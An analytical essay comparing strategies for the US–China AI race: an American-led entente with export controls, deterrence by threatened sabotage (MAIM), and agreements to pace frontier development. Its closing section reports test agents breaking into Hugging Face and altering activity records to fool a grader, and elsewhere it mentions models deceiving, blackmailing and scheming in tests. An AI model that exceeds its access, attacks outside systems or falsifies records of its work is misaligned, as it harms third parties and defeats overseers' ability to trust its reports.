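### Companies, allies and limits

Aschenbrenner would merge the leading companies into one government project, while Amodei would keep them separate and competing under common industry standards and regulation. Amodei's approach avoids putting the technology under a single command, but it gives up the freedom a single project would have to slow down on its own.

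Amodei's strategy requires close cooperation between these companies and their governments. That cooperation broke down in early 2026. After a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence contracts. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* responded with a roadmap for American allies.

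America's allies might hold little of the coalition's power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that many traditional allies risk being left behind. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier lab is American. The allies' leverage is in the supply chain, since the most advanced chips depend on technology from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States needs the allies' cooperation to deny chips to China, but it could probably set the rules for the finished AI without them.

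The two plans also differ over when to offer rivals terms. Aschenbrenner would wait until the race is effectively decided, whereas Amodei would open the coalition to new members from the beginning, starting with democracies and then admitting other countries that met its standards. The difference is smaller for China. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety now, but expects such talks to go best when the United States has a large lead, and considers a lead necessary for favourable terms.

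The entente goes furthest beyond a national project in the limits that democracies must accept. Amodei wants them to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He asks for great caution, rather than a ban, on autonomous weapons and AI advice on military strategy, because they have legitimate uses. With these, he mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army with nobody in a position to refuse their orders.

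In June 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and make those meant for use against foreign enemies subject to oversight by courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch. The laws would also stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans from private companies to analyse for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

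An article in Current Affairs is only partly fair in accusing Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. When he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, he puts democracies with advanced AI second, behind the CCP and ahead of AI companies, and he warns that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding. The gap in his plan is enforcement, because a coalition could refuse membership to a small country that spied on its citizens but could hardly expel the country with most of the computing power.

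### How chips become a lead

Anthropic's case for export controls rests on the many uses of computing power. Developers need chips to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a country cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. As AI takes over more AI research, a country with more computing power can also run more AI systems as researchers to develop the next model. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a durable advantage in AI.

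Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls on chips, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

A ratio like this can be converted into time. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as its rival, and both multiply their compute by *g* every year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after

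ln *R* / ln *g* years.

At an illustrative growth rate of fourfold a year, an 11-fold advantage in compute equals a lead of about 21 months. That happens to fall within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in by 2028. The calculation is crude because a country's total compute differs from what one company can devote to one model.

Yet Anthropic puts the present American lead in models at only "several months" or more. It explains the difference by China's talent and by three ways round the controls:

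- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Data centres abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The law covers the sale of chips but not their use from a distance.
- **Distillation.** Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, collect the models' answers and train their own models on them.

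If these leaks explain the difference, stopping them should widen the lead. But compute may matter less than Anthropic thinks, in which case better enforcement would help less than hoped. Anthropic points out that executives at Chinese labs complain of scarce chips and blame the controls. This is useful evidence, though the executives have a reason to complain, because they want to buy more chips. Anthropic has an interest too, since its recommendations would protect its products from copying.

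Some critics fear that export controls will push China to develop its own chip industry faster. Amodei replies that China is determined to do so anyway, and Anthropic notes that Beijing's main investment programmes began before the controls. In a footnote, Amodei grants that the controls can hold China back for at most a few years, because after that it will make enough chips of its own. The delay therefore helps only if powerful AI arrives within that time. He would refuse to sell chips even if powerful AI took longer, but the refusal would then achieve much less.

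The controls also work only if the government keeps to them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, traces restrictions on chip-making equipment back to 2019 and on AI chips to 2022, with repeated tightening since. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, a rule since rescinded. Such caps might have made smuggling harder, but they would have denied chips to many of the countries a coalition would hope to recruit. Allowing H200 sales to China goes against Amodei's advice more directly. He acknowledges that American policymakers have largely rejected even the simple measures he proposes.

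### How far ahead is the United States?

Nobody has a direct measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that two Chinese models are four to seven months behind the frontier, but it tested only cyber tasks. A model can be close to the best at finding software vulnerabilities and much further behind at research or military planning, or the reverse.

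Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. This lag can differ from China's lag behind the United States, though people often treat the two as the same because many leading open models are Chinese. American companies also release open models, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs now seem to keep their best models closed. The open-model lag could therefore grow even while China catches up.

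Any comparison of released models also leaves out models that companies keep private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a test of publicly available models would have understated the American lead. A lab that uses distillation, training its model on an American model's answers, may also do well on a benchmark without having learned how to build the next model, and it would fall behind if it lost access to those answers.

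Several evaluations of Chinese models concern safety rather than capability. In April 2026, for instance, an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. A model could fail that test whether it was very capable or mediocre.

By Anthropic's own descriptions, the present is closer to the scenario it fears than to the one it wants. In the bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months" behind, and Anthropic estimated the gap in May 2026 at several months at least. The entente already has an advantage in chips, but it would still have to create most of the lead in models that is supposed to give it time for caution.

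It is also unclear how large a lead the coalition would need for military superiority. Amodei compares an army without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of only 12 to 24 months. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) observes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous study. Armies and factories would also have to put the better models to use, and Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster.

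Nuclear weapons add to the uncertainty. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei suggests that AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, and he adds that it might mislead the people who operate nuclear weapons. Surveillance and propaganda might also take over a country so gradually that there was never a clear moment for a nuclear response. He presents these as possibilities too dangerous to ignore, which is a good reason for a democracy not to fall behind. But to make China give up, the coalition would need methods it could count on.

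### Could anyone win the race?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, attacked the strategy in the month Amodei published it. His subtitle calls it the "AGI entente delusion". He argues that it is against American interests whatever one thinks of China, because the only winners of an AGI race would be machines. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, has set out the reasoning:

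1. Nobody yet knows how to control or align AI far more intelligent than people.
2. A competitive race leaves no opportunity to find out, and gives competitors every incentive to hand decisions and power to AI.
3. The race therefore almost inevitably ends with an AI that nobody controls.
4. It then makes no difference which country built it.

Tegmark's argument is compatible with everything Amodei says about the horrors of AI-powered autocracy. Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that stay under human control and do useful work without becoming generally superhuman.

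Whether anyone can win the race depends on how likely loss of control is. If the chance were 10 percent, a race would be extremely dangerous, but someone would probably win it. In his later essay, Amodei says he thinks people who predict certain doom mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal and therefore seeks power, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models acquire a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. This weakens the argument for one route to disaster, but Amodei admits that others remain. Models have already deceived, blackmailed and schemed in tests, and a model with an unstable personality could be dangerous without seeking power as a means to a goal.

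A stronger reply for Amodei is that the coalition can extend a 6-month lead to 18 months either by reaching powerful AI a year sooner or by delaying its rival by a year. Going faster leaves researchers less time for alignment, whereas delaying the rival preserves that time and lets the leader slow down with less fear of being overtaken. The loss of control that Tegmark warns of is therefore a reason not to scale quickly, but it can also be a reason to deny chips to a less careful rival. Amodei's 2024 strategy called for both approaches, and by January 2026 he was emphasizing delay more.

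Two problems remain with this reply. First, export controls do not address the race among American companies, and a company that slows down on its own may lose to another. Amodei wants regulation to address this, but he also says that the money at stake makes even mild rules hard to pass. Second, the reply assumes that China cannot be persuaded to hold back. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark describes a camp that treats superintelligence as inevitable, citing capitalism or China, and concludes that its own side should build it first. Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor fits this description well.

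If an agreement with China could be verified, leading and losing would no longer be the only options. In September 2026, Amodei himself called for the industry to pace the frontier. But Tegmark's tool AI proposal, like any other restraint, requires every country that could build something more powerful to refrain, and he needs a way to make sure they do.

### What the entente has to assume

| Premise | Status | If we drop it |
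|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives within a few years, before China can make enough chips of its own | Stated | Export controls run out before the critical period |
| Tighter controls can widen a lead of months to one or two years | Stated; the present leaks make it hard to test | The race stays neck and neck |
| The United States and its allies will enforce the controls | Needed; Amodei admits that policymakers have largely resisted | China keeps its access to American chips |
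| That lead gives military superiority, even over a nuclear power | Stated as an aim; defended only as a possibility | The coalition has a carrot but no stick |
| Other countries prefer the coalition's terms to cheaper Chinese AI | Implied | China is not isolated |
| China's rulers will accept the bargain and not attack or hold out | Undefended | The strategy leads to a long standoff or a war |
| Developers can align powerful AI in the time the lead provides | Implied; Amodei thinks the odds are good | Tegmark is right that nobody wins |
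| Competing companies will use that time for safety | Needed; Amodei relies on regulation that does not yet exist | The lead buys more capable AI but no extra safety |
| Democracies will limit their own use of AI | Stated as a requirement, with no means of enforcing it on the United States | The coalition could become what it opposes |
| No enforceable agreement to stop or substantially slow down is available | Stated in January 2026 | Mutual restraint might be safer than leading |
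| AI-powered autocracy is bad enough to justify the risks of going ahead | Stated | A lead is possible but may not be worth pursuing |

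## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope that China will accept terms once it has clearly lost. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a state in that position would attack its rival's AI project before the rival could finish it. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argue that fear of such attacks can deter every state from seeking dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and prefer it to both a moratorium and an American monopoly.

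### Why a rival would attack

A state that falls behind in AI faces two dangers. Its rival might build superintelligence, keep control of it and overpower everyone else, perhaps despite their nuclear weapons. Or the rival might lose control of the superintelligence, which would then threaten every country, including the one that built it. Either danger gives the state that is behind a reason to stop the project, so it doesn't need to know which will happen. The rival's promises wouldn't reassure it much. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

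They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. A recursion could turn a short lead into a large gap. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a recursion made research ten times faster, the leader would make five years of progress, at the old pace, in those six months.

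Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but this would slow them down in the race. A state that understands this should expect to lose its project before it succeeds, so it should not make the bid.

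That last step needs more than vulnerable data centres. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who criticised MAIM for RAND, point out that a state which halts its own programme loses it just as surely as one whose rival destroys it. Why not try, then? Let *V* be what a state expects to gain if its bid escapes sabotage, *c* what a failed bid costs it beyond the loss of the programme, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. The threat deters only if

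*s* × *c* > (1 − *s*) × *V*, so that *s* > *V* / (*V* + *c*).

If *c* is zero, sabotage deters only if it is certain to succeed. If *c* is a ninth of *V*, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter, and if *c* equals *V*, more than half the time. Money already spent doesn't count towards *c*, because the state loses it even if it halts.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist at all costs, but they reply that the threat would be useful even against one that did. It could push that state towards less risky methods than a recursion and force it to spend resources on protection. This is a reasonable defence of making the threat, but it means accepting that some states might not give up the bid.

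### The ladder and its safeguards

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, describes the possible responses as an escalation ladder. Its rungs are roughly these:

1. Covert sabotage
2. Overt cyberattacks
3. Physical attacks on AI facilities
4. Broader hostilities, which threaten targets unrelated to AI

Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough. Attacks on the project itself are *deterrence by denial*, which makes the bid likely to fail. The top rung, attacks on other targets, is *deterrence by punishment*, which would leave the state worse off even if its bid succeeded. Punishment raises *c*, so it can deter when sabotage is unreliable, but Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate.

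Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to stop states from escalating by mistake. States would discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable, and revise these judgements as the technology changed. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. More transparency would help a rival distinguish a data centre running a recursion from one that merely runs consumer services. Inspections, partly by AI, and checks on the location of chips would eventually supplement spying. States would also avoid protecting their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a race.

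Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence. They expect the threat of sabotage to help bring about this move, since governments won't quickly accept inspections without a strong reason.

Abecassis thinks this plan is circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency but can't tell when to carry out the threat without transparency. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which means starting near the top of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with each state's own spies and saboteurs and add inspections later. That solves the problem if spies can learn enough to make the first threats credible.

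### Pre-emption and nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would surely retaliate. In a critique written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and conclude that AI lacks or may lack them.

| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
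|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Progress towards superintelligence is gradual | A recursion is a usable line, and ambiguous lines can deter too |
| The victim sees the missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and their power is hard to judge | Transparency measures would improve the view |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-enabled attacks may be untraceable | Fear of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
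| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Protection is slow and costly |
| Nuclear weapons stay under control | AI might not | This is a further reason to deter a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | They do not yet | Norms will adapt as officials see the danger |

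Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparisons with MAD judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Under MAD, a state responds to an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival can finish a dangerous project. They compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objections about attribution and retaliation, but unlike Iran, the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons.

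Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that rivals have respected this threat although nobody knows exactly which attacks would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 US nuclear posture review, but conclude that it might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they could protect the racing country against sabotage.

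### Does the standoff exist yet?

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states are already approaching MAIM. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article arguing for MAIM, says that it "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Both are descriptive claims, about what states do or will do. The normative claim is that states should preserve the standoff and make it more stable. A defender of the paper, replying below Wildeford and Delaney's article, admitted that the paper could have separated the two kinds of claim better. He took the descriptive claim to be that states have the means and motive to cripple one another's large AI projects.

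Even if a rival has the means and motive for sabotage, it deters the leading state only if that state expects an attack and holds back because of it. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress. Wildeford and Delaney answered in effect that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable.

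The second half of that contrast has weakened. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, and the bombing shows only that a state will attack data centres in war, which is much less than MAIM assumes.

Delaney gives the descriptive claim a probability of about 25 percent, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. His main reasons for the figures he gives its three premises are as follows:

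- **China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence (70 percent).** China watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. It might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it.
- **China then acts (60 percent).** It has little reason to trust American restraint, but it will fear escalation and may think it can catch up by stealing models.
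- **The United States backs down (60 percent).** Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might offer to restrain itself in return. But hawks could prevail, or Washington might think China was bluffing.

These figures also imply probabilities for the other possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
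| China expects it but does not act | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China acts and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

If China acts, there is a 40 percent chance that the United States refuses to yield. Refusal could lead to the outcomes that critics of MAIM fear most, but it needn't mean a world war, since the United States might continue developing AI in protected data centres.

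Hendrycks and Khoja would probably raise Delaney's first figure, because they assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's importance as American ones. Raising it to 90 percent would increase the result from 25 to 32 percent. If the chance that China would attack a nuclear power were only 30 percent, half of Delaney's second figure, the result would instead fall from 25 to 13 percent.

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the three figures is valid even if the premises are not "largely independent", as Delaney says they are. Independence matters when we change one figure and leave the others alone. As he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight. Raising only the third figure to 90 percent gives a product of 38 percent, but if China then becomes 80 percent likely to act, the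 product is 50 percent.

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. But if Washington held back because it feared sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded without any attack, and the premise would be false. His 25 percent is therefore better read as the chance of attacks followed by a settlement, and the chance that MAIM slows AI in some way could be higher.

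The normative claim also depends on the value of each outcome. Suppose an American thinks that researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment in a race and an 80 percent chance after a long joint slowdown. She values a future shared with China at 70 percent of one led by America, and counts nuclear war or a failure of alignment as zero. A successful standoff is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for racing. Assuming that racing carries no risk of war, she should prefer the standoff only if its risk of nuclear war is below about 11 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja would reject that assumption, because they think a race without MAIM's safeguards is more likely to lead to war.

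### Red lines and what a rival can see

Abecassis argues that deterrence works only if a state cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line, its rival can monitor the line, and both know where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because a developer that already uses AI for autonomous software work may be only a short step from AI that recursively improves AI, which would leave rivals little time to respond.

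The developer can also approach the red line gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Amodei said in June 2026 that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, which shows how far AI assistance can go without anyone calling it a recursion. An earlier red line might forbid a great deal of ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has less information than they do.

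Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people, and no one has taken down the American power grid even though the US government never specified which cyberattacks it would punish. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who fly more cautiously near NATO countries than they would if nobody ever shot at them.

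All of these examples, however, involve acts that the other side can see. Everyone would notice the collapse of the American grid, and the uncertainty is about the response. But a rival might not know that a recursion had happened.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that rivals can most easily watch chips, computing power and data centres, but that better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, so a spy agency that counted only chips would have missed R1's importance.

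Watching for more signs of a rival's progress would help, but there are many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American labs are poorly secured and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. Spying also makes the rivalry worse, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can steal its methods. And a state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

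A simple calculation shows how much trouble false alarms could cause. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is secretly running a recursion. Intelligence agencies detect a real one 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

Two out of three alarms would be false, but a government would still have reason to strike if it considered missing a recursion more than about twice as bad as attacking needlessly. Arnold worries that each side will also anticipate the other's alarm and feel pressure to attack first.

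Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but they attribute that risk to the race for superintelligence. MAIM at least proposes inspections and discussions of red lines. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unregulated race would be calmer, but it doesn't show that MAIM is safe before the inspections exist. Until then, states would be preparing attacks and learning to see some AI projects as acts of war while relying on the poor information Arnold describes.

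### Preventive war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider this backwards because the bid for total dominance coerces everyone else, while the threat is self-defence. Calling it self-defence may help a government justify an attack to its own citizens and allies. But the attacked state will refrain from retaliating only if it also sees the attack as self-defence, and it may sincerely believe that its own project was defensive too.

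Beliefs about AI affect the risk of war even without a formal doctrine of sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarized their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It warned that people who advise governments could also make leaders more willing to attack by informing them about what AI might do.

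Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of a race to superintelligence, because China won't threaten to stop a project that doesn't worry it. But making China more aware of those dangers could also lead it to choose war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it feared its rivals' AI projects and lost hope of disrupting them or stealing their models. It has less reason to go that far if limited sabotage can succeed. Leaving AI projects vulnerable might therefore prevent a war, provided that the sabotage works and the target doesn't respond by escalating.

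### Hardened and scattered computing

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed for long. A developer could train its models at several sites, move the work after an attack or build in protected underground facilities. Abecassis adds that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy hardware, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, he often saw the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other. This slowed both sides but did not stop AI development in any of the rounds he saw. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and a game's outcome depends partly on what its designers assume about sabotage.

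A delay might still be enough to preserve the balance of power. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays the United States by six months, China can catch up without destroying the American project. This works only if the damage is one-sided, because equal delays would leave the gap unchanged. Sabotage can also make a surviving project less valuable because, as Delaney notes, a government that suspects tampering may not trust its own AI with military work.

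Hendrycks and Khoja think that hardening would at least be slow, expensive and revealing. If a state protected its projects heavily and refused both transparency and negotiation, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intent. But there are innocent reasons to protect a data centre, and every cloud company has had one since the Iranian bombings. International relations scholars call it a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe. The dilemma is unusually sharp under MAIM because the rival's safety depends on being able to attack.

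Two RAND proposals would accept more protection. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, since there is less reason to attack a target that can survive and carry on. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

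This advice contradicts MAIM's advice to leave projects vulnerable. Which is better depends largely on whether being first to AGI brings an overwhelming advantage. If it doesn't, states can protect their AI and tolerate a rival's progress. But if it does, resilience also protects any bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller worry mainly about the expectation of such an advantage, which could drive a race even if it turned out to be wrong.

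### Losing control by default

Besides its claims about the balance of power, MAIM has an easily missed premise about losing control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that loss of control is the default outcome of a recursion run at full speed. Hendrycks and Khoja's later defence makes the milder claim that a recursion is "a plausible path to losing control". The difference affects both sides of the standoff.

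For the state considering a bid, the gain *V* depends on whether it can control what it builds. If *k* is the chance that it keeps control, *W* the value of dominance and *D* the harm from losing control, then

*V* = *k* × *W* − (1 − *k*) × *D*.

If *W* and *D* are equal, *V* is positive only if *k* is above one half. A government that shared the authors' view of a full-speed recursion would therefore have good reason not to start one, even if no one threatened it. The threat matters most against governments that disagree and think their own engineers can keep control. Those governments are also likely to see sabotage as an attempt to deny them victory, which makes them less likely to back down.

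The premise that a rival would lose control of its AI leaves the state making the threat with fewer peaceful ways out. If China feared only American dominance, it might be satisfied with staying close behind or stealing the latest model. If it also expected the Americans to lose control, neither option would make it safe, and its own recursion would be just as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have cause for grave concern. The standoff would then have to last until researchers could make a slower recursion safe, and keeping the two countries level would not be enough.

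### Secure against terrorists, open to rival states

The other neglected premise is the one that Barnett and Scher noticed: security must keep out terrorists but not rival states. If *T* is the ability of the most capable terrorist group and *N* that of the rival state, a project's security *S* has to satisfy

*T* < *S* < *N*.

Delaney advises MAIM's supporters not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, in an attempt to keep *S* below *N*. But if AI makes small groups better at hacking, *T* rises and the range narrows. With several rivals, *N* has to be the ability of the weakest state the scheme is meant to reassure. Security low enough for Russia to breach might let in others as well.

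Developers could try to avoid the problem by guarding their models closely while leaving the buildings exposed in remote places. Terrorists would then struggle to steal the models, and a major power could still destroy the site. But this would take away the quieter forms of sabotage and leave rivals with only the most dangerous ones. Delaney's advice to MAIM's supporters is meant to keep cyberattacks effective, so that states are less likely to resort to missile strikes.

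A project that is vulnerable to sabotage also tends to be vulnerable to theft. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft also gives a dangerous model to a second government, whose security may be worse than the first's. Inspections could reduce the need for spying, but only if they revealed what a project was doing without revealing how to copy it.

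### The premises of deterrence

| Premise | Status | If we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sole control of superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, even nuclear powers | Stated | Rivals have less reason to risk an attack, and resilience looks better than vulnerability |
| Losing control is the default outcome of a full-speed recursion | Stated in the original paper; defended later as a serious risk | Rivals might be satisfied with keeping up |
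| Governments will recognise these dangers in time | Stated | Nobody makes the threat until it is too late |
| A recursion takes long enough, and is visible enough, for rivals to respond | Stated; depends on spying until inspections exist | States miss real bids or attack harmless projects |
| AI projects remain easier to sabotage than to protect | Stated for present technology | A determined state can race in protected or scattered sites |
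| A failed bid costs much more than giving up, or sabotage is almost certain to work | Needed; Hendrycks and Khoja argue that weaker threats would still help | A state has little to lose by trying |
| States will attack a nuclear-armed rival's project, and the rival will back down | Implied; Delaney gives each step about 60 percent | The threat is a bluff, or it leads to war |
| Security can keep out terrorists but not rival states | Implied | Either dangerous models spread or sabotage stops working |
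| States will use the time gained to build a more stable arrangement | Stated as a hope | A temporary standoff has to last indefinitely |
| The risk of war under MAIM is worth accepting, given the alternatives | Stated | The standoff might happen, but nobody should try to preserve it |

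## Slowing frontier development by agreement

Under MAIM, states hold back because they fear sabotage. In 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI proposed that companies and governments instead slow down by agreement, which they call pacing. The main statements of this position are an open letter from AI company employees and an essay by Amodei. Amodei wants considerably more than the employees request.

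### From preparing a slowdown to asking for one

More than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number at launch. By early August there were 1,324, and the software developer Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Their argument has four steps:

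1. Society may need the option to buy time, so that it can deal with new risks and strengthen oversight as AI development becomes automated.
2. Competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.
3. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.
4. So the US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

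The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories want to prepare for future coordination. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who considers today's models safe could sign if she thinks a slowdown might one day be necessary.

Amodei went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

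- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, including an antitrust waiver, because competitors may not normally make such agreements.
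- **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

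### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has made progress much faster since the summer. The second is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI exploits software vulnerabilities. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts how the agents communicated through a software repository shared by their supposedly separate test environments, broke into Hugging Face together and altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed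 at finding out how the scoring worked. In other, less severe cases, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in July.

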